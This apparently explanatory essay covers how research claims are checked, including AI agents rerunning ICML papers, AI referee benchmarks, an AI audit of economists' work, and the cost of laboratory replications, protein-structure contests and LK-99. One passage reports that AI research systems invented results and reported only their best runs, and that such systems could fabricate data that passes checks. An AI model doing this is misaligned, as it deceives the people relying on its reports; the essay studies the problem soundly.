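These scores do not mean that 70 per cent of the claims are false. When SAI excluded experiments that its agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware to run, the median rose to between 42 and 50 per cent. Many of the remaining failures came from missing files or broken software, and four papers relied on AI models that their owners had withdrawn. An overseer who accepted only papers scoring above 80 per cent would reject 84 of the 92, probably including much correct work.

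But some failures were real discrepancies. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but in the model its authors released, 6.31 per cent were trained. A referee could not have noticed this without opening the files.

*ReproBridge* (2026) gives a much higher success rate for papers from the same conference. It covers 36 papers from the next tier down, the "spotlights". Of the 1,463 results in their main tables, 1,029 (70.3 per cent) were compatible with the published numbers. The two projects' rates don't conflict, because they counted different things. *ReproBridge* leaves out papers that had no available code, needed too much computing or relied on closed models. It also counts individual numbers for each paper's own method, whereas many claims compare that method with rivals, so the checker has to run those too.

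Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised a larger and looser exercise that summer. In 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 per cent. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a failed reproduction by one team is weak evidence against a paper.

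Many of the attempts were probably small. The organisers offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). SAI estimated from Google's list prices that the median cost of fully rerunning an oral paper would be about $8,900. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Someone who reruns a study avoids the thinking and failed attempts that led to the result, but still pays the full cost of the final experiments. The gap between verification and generation is therefore widest for results that took a long search but a short final run.

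### Twelve sizes for one group of stars

Rerunning code repeats any mistake in the code. Rebuilding the analysis from the written method avoids this but depends on how completely the authors described what they did.

Wang and colleagues had agents rebuild a 2022 study in which Hans-Walter Rix and others examined old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed the main finding, that these stars are concentrated towards the centre. The agents had more trouble with the size of the group, which the paper gives as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light-years). They could not even recover the sample, because the paper's selection rule gave them nearly 30,000 stars, while Rix and his colleagues had used between 18,000 and 20,000.

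The agents could still select the stars in three reasonable ways, include or exclude the region near the plane of the galaxy, and choose whether to correct a small bias in the stars' *parallaxes*, the tiny shifts in apparent position from which astronomers calculate distance. The team fixed all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses before running any of them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One analysis that used the whole sky and corrected the parallaxes gave about 2.70.

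The parallax correction is only 0.02 milliarcseconds, but it matters because the stars are so far away. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds, so a measured parallax of 0.125 gives a distance of 8 kiloparsecs, roughly as far as the centre of the galaxy. Adding the correction reduces the distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read the correction in the paper by Rix and his colleagues, but they did not realise that it belonged in this calculation until they saw how much it changed the results.

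Matching the published number was weak evidence that the agents had found the original method. If twelve results were evenly spaced from 2.16 to 3.53, any published value in that range would be within about 0.06 of one of them. Someone who tries many analyses until one matches can therefore "reproduce" a wrong number almost as easily as a right one. Fixing the list of analyses in advance doesn't remove this weakness, but it shows how much the answer depends on choices the paper leaves open.

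Wang and colleagues found at least one such ambiguity in eleven of the thirteen *Nature* papers. They warn that these are not necessarily errors, since a specialist may know what the authors meant. Their own preprint also leaves out details, with blanks where the names of the AI models and the number of runs should be.

This also happens outside astronomy. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The spread shows how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. Even if all 29 had agreed, they could all have been wrong for the same reason, for example if the data did not record how the players had behaved.

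### AI as a referee

Reading a paper for errors is harder to score than rerunning its code, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in any paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested AI models on known errors. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best of six models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of its flags matched a known error. Some of the other flags may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

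REPRO-Bench, which Chuxuan Hu and colleagues published the same year, tests whether an AI can judge reproducibility. Agents received 112 social science papers with their data and code, and rated how reproducible each paper's findings were on a scale from 1 to 4. The right ratings were known because people had already assessed the papers' reproducibility. The best existing agent was right 21.4 per cent of the time, worse than random guessing. An agent the team built for the task reached 36.6 per cent.

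AI companies have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are poor evidence of what AI could do by late 2026. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts checked 316 of the flagged errors and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent.

Better models explain only part of the jump from 6 to 83 per cent. SPOT gives credit only for a particular serious error, while Bianchi and colleagues counted any objective mistake, and more than half of what they found was in formulas and other mathematics. An AI can be good at finding wrong signs and still miss a flaw that invalidates the paper. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University similarly found that, in papers on economic theory, AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace the human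 judgment needed to find one.

Kosmos, an AI system that Edison Scientific released in 2025, reads papers, analyses a dataset and writes a report with its conclusions. Experts judged 102 statements from its reports and found 79.4 per cent of them accurate. The figure was 85.5 per cent for statements about data analysis and 82.1 per cent for statements about the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation.

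Only 19 statements were of this last type, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Still, it makes sense that accuracy would fall as a statement goes further beyond the data. This is a problem for an overseer who reruns the code, because doing so tests the statements that Kosmos most often got right and can miss a wrong interpretation of correct calculations.

### 2,035 problems

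In autumn 2026 an anonymous auditor used AI to check 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of the richest Americans' wealth have influenced the debate over taxing it. The results appeared on a website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, which the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised on 28 October in a blog post of the same name.

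Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited each paper, recalculating its main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from the original statistics. A third agent tried to refute every claimed problem, discarded the ones it refuted, and searched for problems that both auditors had missed. The website lists 2,035 problems, 147 of them marked as serious enough to change a headline number.

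Roger Pielke, a political scientist who writes about climate and disasters, notes that the auditor divided the 147 into 53 major defects and 94 major "contested choices". The auditor also concluded that none was severe enough to overturn a paper's core result. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a wealth tax for billionaires.

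Two of the entries show why a flag needs checking. In one paper, Saez and Zucman count all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear some of it. Economists have long disagreed about this, and no recalculation will settle it. The other entry concerns a Danish study of how pensioners respond to a limit on their savings. Saez and two colleagues attribute the response to a yearly cash payment, but the same limit also governs a health subsidy. An AI found this good objection to a causal reading without new data, but the objection establishes only that the effect of the cash alone is unknown. Measuring that effect would take something like a rule change that altered only one of the benefits.

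According to the website, 97 per cent of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction make the paper's claim look stronger than it should. The economists may have favoured choices that helped their case, but the grading method could also explain the figure. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's main claim, so an error that made the claim look too weak would tend to get a low grade or none. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to grade errors by size regardless of direction, and preferably run the same audit on economists who reach the opposite conclusions.

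The total of 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper, means little by itself, because the number of flags evidently depends a great deal on who is counting and what they count. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes an exercise in which *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine examined 100 papers accepted by the five leading economics journals, using several AI models and a brief human review. They flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and found at least one grave error in one paper in ten.

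Checking the 2,035 flagged problems at one hour each would take an economist about a year of full-time work. Even if 95 per cent of the flags were correct, about 100 would be wrong, and readers would not know which. Anyone can confirm an arithmetic slip in minutes, but other flags require a judgment about which assumptions are reasonable. According to Pielke, the auditor published neither the code nor the data, so readers cannot rerun the audit or find out how many versions preceded the published one. A motive to embarrass the authors is a reason to want those records, though it wouldn't make any particular flag false.

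### Where the cheapness stops

Pielke nevertheless thinks that checking published research now takes far less work than it used to. Earlier in 2026 he used Claude Code to redo a 1999 paper of his own. The paper had found that hurricanes do more damage in the United States in La Niña years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually cool, than in El Niño years, when it is warm. The result held with newer temperature and damage records and a slightly different definition of the two kinds of year. It also held for the 28 hurricane seasons since.

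Other evidence supports him. *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025) reports that, in feasibility tests, the time needed to reproduce a paper fell from more than 30 hours to about one. Brodeur and Barbarioli argue in *The Replication Engine* that earlier projects could not keep up with three million new papers a year because specialists had to check each paper by hand.

Ma (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that AI has made papers much easier to write but not comparably easier to verify. One person can now produce many plausible papers, and each needs its own check. Ma cites automated checkers' poor results on benchmarks, but such results go out of date quickly. Ma's stronger argument is that papers leave much of their reasoning implicit, so every checker has to reconstruct it. Wang and colleagues' agents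 had this difficulty with the parallax correction. Ma proposes that authors supply a structured record of their claims and evidence.

Pielke makes the stronger case about how much work it takes to repeat a calculation, except for papers that need enormous amounts of computing. A group of fewer than 1,300 people could not have examined 2,226 papers in 19 days without AI. But his hurricane study also shows the limits of checking with AI. Both the old and the new temperature records start from measurements that ships took at sea, and the damage figures start from what people reported at the time. An AI can compare such records with one another, but it cannot measure the damage from 1926 again.

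Reproducing a study by rerunning its code checks more in machine learning than in most sciences. A machine-learning experiment is usually a computation, so rerunning the code trains the model again and produces new measurements. In biology, the code normally starts from a file of measurements, so rerunning it checks how the published table was calculated from that file, but not the laboratory work that produced the measurements.

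The limitation matters more when an AI supplies the data as well as the paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two AI research systems and found that they invented results when experiments went badly. The systems also repeated experiments and reported only the best outcome, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Shah said this took "a lot of sleuthing" to find. An AI that can write the paper can easily make an invented dataset pass all four desk checks by keeping the numbers consistent, supplying code that runs, describing the method completely and making the effect large enough to survive other analyses.

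Records of what the AI did would expose some of these tricks. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83 per cent came with published code, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A complete trace can show that an agent ran an experiment nine times and reported only the best result, but in a laboratory experiment it cannot show whether somebody put the right sample in the right tube.

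## What it costs to repeat an experiment

Somebody usually has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the right sample went into the right tube. They have to buy new cells, raise new mice or recruit new people. They also have to work out what the original researchers did, how large the new experiment should be, and what would count as getting the same result.

Drug companies sometimes replicate published findings before investing in them. According to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, Bayer and Amgen each tried to reproduce prominent findings, many of them about cancer. One company succeeded with 11 per cent and the other with 25 per cent. Neither released its data or named the effects it had tested, so outsiders could not verify the results.

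The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did the same kind of work in public from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and recorded what went wrong.

### From 193 experiments to 50

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 |
| Still planned after contact with the original authors | 110 |
| Protocol submitted for peer review | 97 |
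| Protocol accepted | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

Most of the losses came before lab work began. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking questions. Some papers left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, or on which days they measured the tumours. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41 per cent of the experiments, but gave no help or didn't reply for 32 per cent.

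The team needed materials it couldn't buy, such as a particular cell line or strain of mouse, for 136 experiments, and the original authors offered to share them for 94. One laboratory agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the replicators made the plasmid themselves.

Experts had already reviewed the protocols, but 51 of the 76 experiments the laboratories started still needed changes, and the laboratories managed to make all the necessary changes for only 21 of those. One experiment, meant to test whether killing certain blood-vessel cells shrinks brain tumours in mice, required at least 80 per cent of the cancer cells to carry an inserted gene. The replicators tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80 per cent. They stopped before testing the claim because the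 costs kept rising.

*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes eleven papers that the project's team could not finish replicating, though reviewers had approved the protocols. Work on four of them produced no experimental results.

The team failed to complete 143 of the 193 experiments, or 74 per cent, so trying to check an influential cancer experiment most often produced no answer. The unfinished experiments aren't evidence against the original findings, since the team dropped some workable ones early on to save money for others.

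The completed replications took 197 weeks on average, nearly four years, and the final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. Errington and colleagues suggest that this is modest compared with what other laboratories lose by building on a finding that doesn't hold. That argument is reasonable for a few influential papers, but less reassuring for an overseer with 1,000 claims from an AI, who would pay about $53 million to repeat one such experiment for each.

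### Sixty-four people or 250

The replicators also have to choose a sample size. Suppose the original study compared a treated group with an untreated one. The *standardised effect*, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The study's *power* is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the effect really has size d. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

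n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. An effect of 0.5 takes about 63 people per group, or 64 by a more exact calculation. An effect of 0.25 takes about 250, because halving the effect quadruples the sample.

Now suppose the paper reported an effect of 0.5 from 64 people per group, but the true effect is 0.25. A replicator who believes the paper will also recruit 64 per group. That replication has only a 29 per cent chance of reaching significance, so it will probably fail even though the effect is real. A fair check needs 250 people per group, about four times as many as the original study.

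Published effects can be inflated like this without any dishonesty. With 64 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.25, every significant estimate in the right direction is too large, and these estimates average about 0.46. A journal that prints only significant results will publish effects that average close to 0.5.

The newest large body of evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA set up to study the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80 per cent power takes about 120 people, and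 detecting one of 0.10 takes about 780. The 0.10 median probably mixes small real effects with effects that don't exist, so it isn't a reliable guide to the size of a typical true effect. But it shows why SCORE's replicators were wise to use large samples, with a median size of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies.

The cancer project had less room for this. Its teams planned for at least 80 per cent power to detect the *published* effect, which raised the average number of animals per experiment from 24 to 30. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments with the original results. For the 136 effects originally reported as positive, the median size was 85 per cent smaller in the replications. If an effect really is 15 per cent of its published size, detecting it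 takes 1/0.15², or about 44, times as many animals. That would mean more than 1,300 mice instead of 30, and the true effect may well be zero.

### Did it replicate?

Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, point out that it is hard to say what qualifies as the "same" result, as the sample-size example shows. The original effect of 0.5, from 64 people per group, has a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.15 to 0.85. Suppose a replication finds an effect of 0.25. The table shows which criteria the replication would meet with 64 people per group and with 250, and the share of SCORE's papers that met each criterion.

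| Criterion for success | 64 per group | 250 per group | SCORE papers that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Fail | Pass | 49% |
| The replication's estimate is inside the original's interval | Pass | Pass | 39% |
| The original's estimate is inside the replication's interval | Pass | Fail | 29% |
| The two studies combined are significant | Pass | Pass | 75% |

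The smaller replication's interval runs from −0.10 to 0.60. It contains zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also contains 0.5, so the result is compatible with the original. The larger replication's interval, from 0.07 to 0.43, excludes both values, so its result is significant but incompatible with the original. Whether either replication supports the paper therefore depends on whether the standard is significance or compatibility with the original result.

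Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria for a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest rate is the least informative because it comes from combining the original study with its replication, which counts the original evidence again, along with any bias in what journals published. The lowest comes from a strict test of effect size, under which a replication also fails if it finds a much *larger* effect than the original.

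An overseer who wants to know whether a treatment does anything should probably look for significance in a large replication. One who has to choose a dose also needs the effect size to match the original. Both have to pick the criterion before seeing the data, because choosing it afterward gives a false claim another way to pass.

About half of the papers replicated by the significance criterion. Small samples can't explain most of the failures, because the replications' median power to detect the published effect was 99.6 per cent. If the published effects had been real and as large as reported, the great majority of the replications would have succeeded.

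For 66 of the 164 papers, SCORE avoided the cost of collecting new data by testing the claim on existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as another survey. These papers replicated about as often as those for which the team collected new data (51 and 48 per cent, respectively). This is possible only where somebody has already gathered suitable data for another purpose, as the OPERA team did with its muons. Time and money also limited which papers SCORE attempted, so its results provide little evidence about the most expensive research.

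### Sixty experiments in Brazil

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative kept its costs far below those of the cancer project by choosing simpler experiments. According to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, the initiative received about $275,000 to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in at least three laboratories each, or roughly $900 to $1,500 per replication. The organisers chose three common methods, which measure how many cells in a dish are alive, how active a gene is, and how anxious a rat or mouse is in a raised maze. They excluded any experiment that needed materials they couldn't buy or that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat.

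The gap between $1,300 and $53,000 is partly due to who did the work. The Brazilian replicators were academic laboratories that volunteered, while the cancer project relied on contract research firms and shared university facilities. But the gap also shows that replication costs vary widely even within laboratory biology, so an average from one project can be wrong by a factor of forty for another.

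Cheap experiments were still hard to repeat properly. The organisers planned 180 replications of 60 experiments, and the laboratories carried out 143. A committee that hadn't seen the results then rejected 53 of these as invalid tests, most often because the laboratory had departed from the protocol or had misjudged what counted as an independent sample. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments, and only nine of the 45 had three valid replications.

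Success rates ranged from 20 to 44 per cent across five criteria. Nine of the 45 experiments gave a significant combined result in the original direction. The replicating laboratories were more lenient, and in 19 cases at least half of those working on the same experiment called it a success. Some replications failed because the replicators' measurements often varied much more than the published ones, which reduced statistical power. Among the 35 experiments with adequate power, 26 per cent gave a significant result, compared with 20 per cent of all 45.

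The organisers expected results in 2021 but first released them in 2025, after the pandemic had closed many of the laboratories for long periods. They then found that their own checks had missed mistakes in compiling the data, and they revised the data for 26 of the 143 replications. Anyone who relies on a replication also has to trust the replicators' lab work and data handling.

### "You did it differently"

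Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the replicators changed something important or lacked the necessary skill. Erkki Ruoslahti's laboratory reported that a peptide helps a cancer drug penetrate tumours in mice. When the cancer project's replication found no significant benefit, Ruoslahti answered that several other laboratories had already confirmed the effect. The original paper did not explain in detail how to grow the tumours, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard method, which may or may not explain the different result.

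The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example. The replicators could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice assumes something about why the original effect occurred.

Researchers are sometimes right to blame a failed replication on how it was done, but they can do this after any failure, which is another form of the experimenter's regress. The objection is much more convincing when they raise it in advance. In one of the cancer project's replications, reviewers approved a plan to use different lines of Ewing's sarcoma cells because the team couldn't get all of the original ones. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells were to blame. They also objected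 to the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original.

The Brazilian project offers a rough test of the reply, because several laboratories repeated the same experiment without knowing the original result. If differences between laboratories were the whole explanation, the original result should differ from the replications about as much as the replications differ from one another. The original differed more, typically by a factor of 1.2, which suggests that something about the published results, such as selective reporting, explains part of the problem. The excess is modest, though, and the replications also disagreed considerably among themselves, so changed conditions may explain much of the rest.

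Researchers can settle a particular case by testing the proposed explanation for the failed replication, for instance by running the experiment with both kinds of cells. One failed replication can therefore require a second, and then a third. If the effect appears only when people with a skill that nobody can write down run the experiment, the claim may still be true, but it is narrower than it sounded in the paper.

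A successful replication can also mislead. Tyner and colleagues point out that the original and the replication may share a faulty measure or a confounding variable. OPERA's second run, for example, had the same loose cable as the first.

### Fifty wells against ten thousand

Whether replication costs less than discovery depends on how much of the discovery one counts.

If we count only the original experiment that worked, replication usually takes at least as much work. The replicator spends months reconstructing the protocol, then repeats the same steps, often with more subjects. If the true effect is half the published size, the replication needs four times as many people as the original, which makes verification harder than generation.

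But researchers rarely succeed at the first attempt, and their failures are part of the cost of the discovery. Suppose they ran N equally expensive experiments to get one result, and replicating it costs r times as much as one of them. Verification then costs r/N times as much as generation. With r = 4, replication is cheaper than the whole search if the researchers ran more than four experiments. Journals seldom report N, so readers usually can't work out the ratio.

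Drug screening is the most favourable case. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 compounds on cells, using one small well for each, and finds one compound that stands out. To confirm the result, it tests that compound at ten doses, with five wells per dose. The confirmation uses 50 wells, which is 50 times as many as the compound's first test but only a two-hundredth as many as the whole screen.

The laboratory can't skip the assay, because the best of 10,000 readings is likely to be a lucky one. If none of the compounds did anything and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the highest reading would still be nearly four standard deviations above the average. Real screens also produce many hits, and the laboratory has to test all the promising ones, so the saving is smaller than 200 to one, by an amount that depends on how many compounds really work.

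Someone asking whether generate-and-verify saves work should count the whole search, because anyone doing the research from scratch would have had to run the failed experiments too. But a funder who already has the result and is deciding whether to spend $53,000 on checking it should ignore the search and compare that price with what a mistake would cost.

When an AI searches by computation, its failed candidates also count toward the cost of generation, but they cost so little that verification can cost more than generation. Suppose an AI scores 10,000 compounds on a computer for one cent each, or $100 in total, and recommends the best. If the confirming assay costs $1,000, verification is ten times as expensive as generation, though the same assay would be cheap compared with a laboratory screen. The assay also isn't a replication, since nobody has done the experiment before.

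The AI is still useful if its ranking is good, because the overseer can then run one assay instead of a screen and save nearly all of the laboratory work. But the work of generating candidates has fallen much further than the work of testing them, so the AI can produce candidates far faster than anyone can test them. If the AI searches by running physical experiments, the cost of the search rises again, because each failure uses up cells, reagents and machine time.

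### What a robot can save

Automated laboratories could reduce the work of repeating an experiment. In 2022 Katherine Roper and colleagues used a robotic system called Eve to test 74 published statements about how drugs change gene activity in breast-cancer cells. Software had extracted candidate statements from more than 12,000 papers. The team found significant evidence that 43 of the 74 results were repeatable under the same conditions, and that 22 held up when a different team tested them or conditions varied. For comparison, the cancer project completed 50 experiments in seven years. Eve's tests were much simpler, since all 74 statements concerned the same kind of measurement and the team used the same two cell lines throughout, so each further claim needed little new design once the procedure worked.

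In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, directing Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best recipe reduced the cost of the protein by about 40 per cent. That saving doesn't show what an independent laboratory would pay to confirm the recipe. But a laboratory that can run 36,000 reactions by robot should be able to repeat a few dozen of them at little extra cost.

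Robots could also remove some of the obstacles that stopped the cancer project, such as missing details. One original author told the replicators to use "a standard procedure", but a robot needs someone to specify every volume, temperature and waiting time. That person can then send the file of instructions to another laboratory. Robots wouldn't help when the owner of a mouse strain won't share it.

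The cancer project's replications took an average of 197 weeks. The experiments took 90 of those weeks, so faster laboratory work could have shortened less than half of the process. The other 107 weeks were spent designing the protocols, getting them through review, preparing, analysing the data, and writing and publishing the results. AI might speed up much of that work, particularly the design and the writing, but it could do less to shorten the experiments, because some of that time is spent waiting for tumours to grow.

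An automated replication on the machine that produced the original result would repeat any errors caused by a fault in that machine. The overseer would do better to send the file to a laboratory with different equipment, even if adapting the protocol uses up some of the saving.

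## Claims one measurement can settle and claims that take years

The cancer project took nearly four years, on average, to repeat an experiment. In the summer of 2023, physicists around the world took less than four weeks to reject a claim that would probably have won a Nobel Prize if true. Faster laboratory work explains only part of the difference, which also depends on exactly what the researchers claimed and how much of the evidence others had already collected.

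### Structures kept secret

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can quickly read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. For decades they tried to calculate the shape from the order instead. Many groups had methods that worked well on proteins whose shapes were already known. This was weak evidence that the methods would work on new proteins, because a group could adjust its method until it produced the known shapes.

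In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years to test such methods fairly. Laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or are about to, agree to keep it secret for a while. The organisers publish only the protein's amino acid sequence, and contestants have a few weeks to submit up to five models of its shape. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structure.

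CASP's main score measures how far each amino acid in the model is from its experimental position, once a computer has lined up the two structures. If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on, then

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

A model scores 89.5 if 70 per cent of its amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all within 8. Moult considers a model that scores around 90 roughly as good as an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of about a hundred other groups.

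A computer can calculate the score in seconds, and the score is very hard to fake. AlphaFold could not have learned the answers, because nobody had published them, and five guesses are far too few to match a complicated shape by luck. CASP therefore works even when a contestant is willing to cheat.

The organisers still wondered whether DeepMind had somehow cheated, *Science* reported. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, set an extra test using a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to determine for ten years. His team had X-ray data from crystals of the protein, but a detector records only the brightness of the diffracted X-rays, and calculating the positions of the atoms also requires their phase. AlphaFold's model let the team estimate the missing phases and check the resulting structure against the data, which took half an hour. Few empirical claims come closer to the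 factors of 8051, because the team had had the data for years and lacked only a good guess to test against them.

CASP can check predictions cheaply because laboratories determine the protein structures for their own research, so the organisers spend almost nothing on them. Stephen Burley and colleagues, who run the US branch of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, estimate that determining one costs about $100,000 on average. Commissioning a hundred for a contest would therefore cost about $10 million. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures from the archive, which would cost roughly $17 billion to determine again.

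AlphaFold's score supports a claim about its average accuracy on proteins like those in the contest. It doesn't establish the accuracy of any particular one of the more than 200 million predicted structures that DeepMind had released by 2022. AlphaFold gives a confidence estimate for each amino acid, but when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data, they found substantial errors in about 10 per cent of the parts with the highest confidence. Somebody designing a drug to fit a small pocket in one protein would still be wise to check the structure by experiment.

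Biologists also disagreed about whether AlphaFold had "solved" protein folding, as many headlines claimed in 2020. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain gets there, and it usually gives one shape even for proteins that switch between several. CASP scores predictions against withheld structures, which normally show only one shape too, so its score can't settle either point.

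Most of the leading groups in the 2022 contest built on AlphaFold 2, and the organisers gave more attention to harder problems, such as predicting RNA structures. Deep-learning methods did worse than human experts on RNA. One likely reason is that biologists have determined far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so AI systems had less to learn from.

### Half floating

Human researchers made the claim that physicists rejected in under four weeks. On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted two papers announcing a superconductor that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields, but every confirmed one needs severe cold or enormous pressure. The material, LK-99, was a lead mineral with copper replacing some of the lead. The team reported that LK-99's resistance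 fell sharply as it cooled to about 105 °C, and showed a sample partly floating above a magnet.

Anyone with a furnace could try to make LK-99, because the recipe used common powders that cost very little and took a few days, with a last stage at 925 °C. Physicists agreed on how to test the product, because measuring resistance and magnetism is routine in laboratories that study superconductors. Dozens of groups started within days.

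Early on, some groups made flakes that half floated, and others found nothing. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that the electrons in such a material might have energies that favour superconductivity, and many people online took this as confirmation. But she had assumed that the copper atoms occupied particular places in the crystal, and her calculation did not show that the material would superconduct.

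The chemist Prashant Jain recognised the temperature as the one at which copper sulphide, a by-product of the recipe, changes its crystal structure, about 104 °C. Physicists in Beijing confirmed that copper sulphide's resistance falls by a factor of thousands when its structure changes. A group at Peking University found that its half-floating flakes were ordinary magnets, which tip up on one edge without leaving the surface. Pascal Puphal and colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Germany grew crystals of LK-99 without the sulphide and found that they were insulators, with resistances in the millions of ohms. *Nature* reported on 16 August, 25 days after the announcement, that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

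Failed attempts alone might not have settled the matter, because the Korean team could have blamed badly made samples, which is the experimenter's regress again. But copper sulphide explained the measurement that had started the excitement about LK-99, just as the loose fibre had explained OPERA's neutrino result. After that, nobody had a strong reason to keep looking for superconductivity in the material.

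A Korean committee of specialists reached the same conclusion in December 2023, although it had no sample from the original team. A member of that team presented a modified version of the material in March 2024 but persuaded few physicists. Anyone with one good sample could still settle the matter within days by sending it to a suitable laboratory, because "some sample of this material superconducts" is an existence claim, like the one about Collins's laser.

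Another claim of room-temperature superconductivity from the same year took longer to discredit than LK-99. Ranga Dias and colleagues reported in *Nature* in March 2023 that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen superconducted at room temperature when squeezed to about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. Testing the claim took specialised equipment. The recipe was much harder to follow than LK-99's, and other groups had trouble reproducing the samples. *Nature* retracted the paper in November, after most of Dias's co-authors had asked it to.

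### Forty-one compounds in seventeen days

Later in 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, seemed to have automated both making and checking new materials. It tried to make 58 compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. AI models proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system had made 41 of the 58 in 17 days.

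The A-Lab checked its products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form regular layers, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart only at angles θ that satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ

where n is a whole number. Each crystal therefore gives a pattern of peaks that serves as a fingerprint. Software can calculate the pattern that a target compound should give and compare it with the measured one. The scan takes minutes, and chemists everywhere accept the method.

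Robert Palgrave of University College London raised doubts online within days. He then examined the published patterns with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and other chemists, and in March 2024 they concluded in *PRX Energy* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's fits to the data were poor. More importantly, about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

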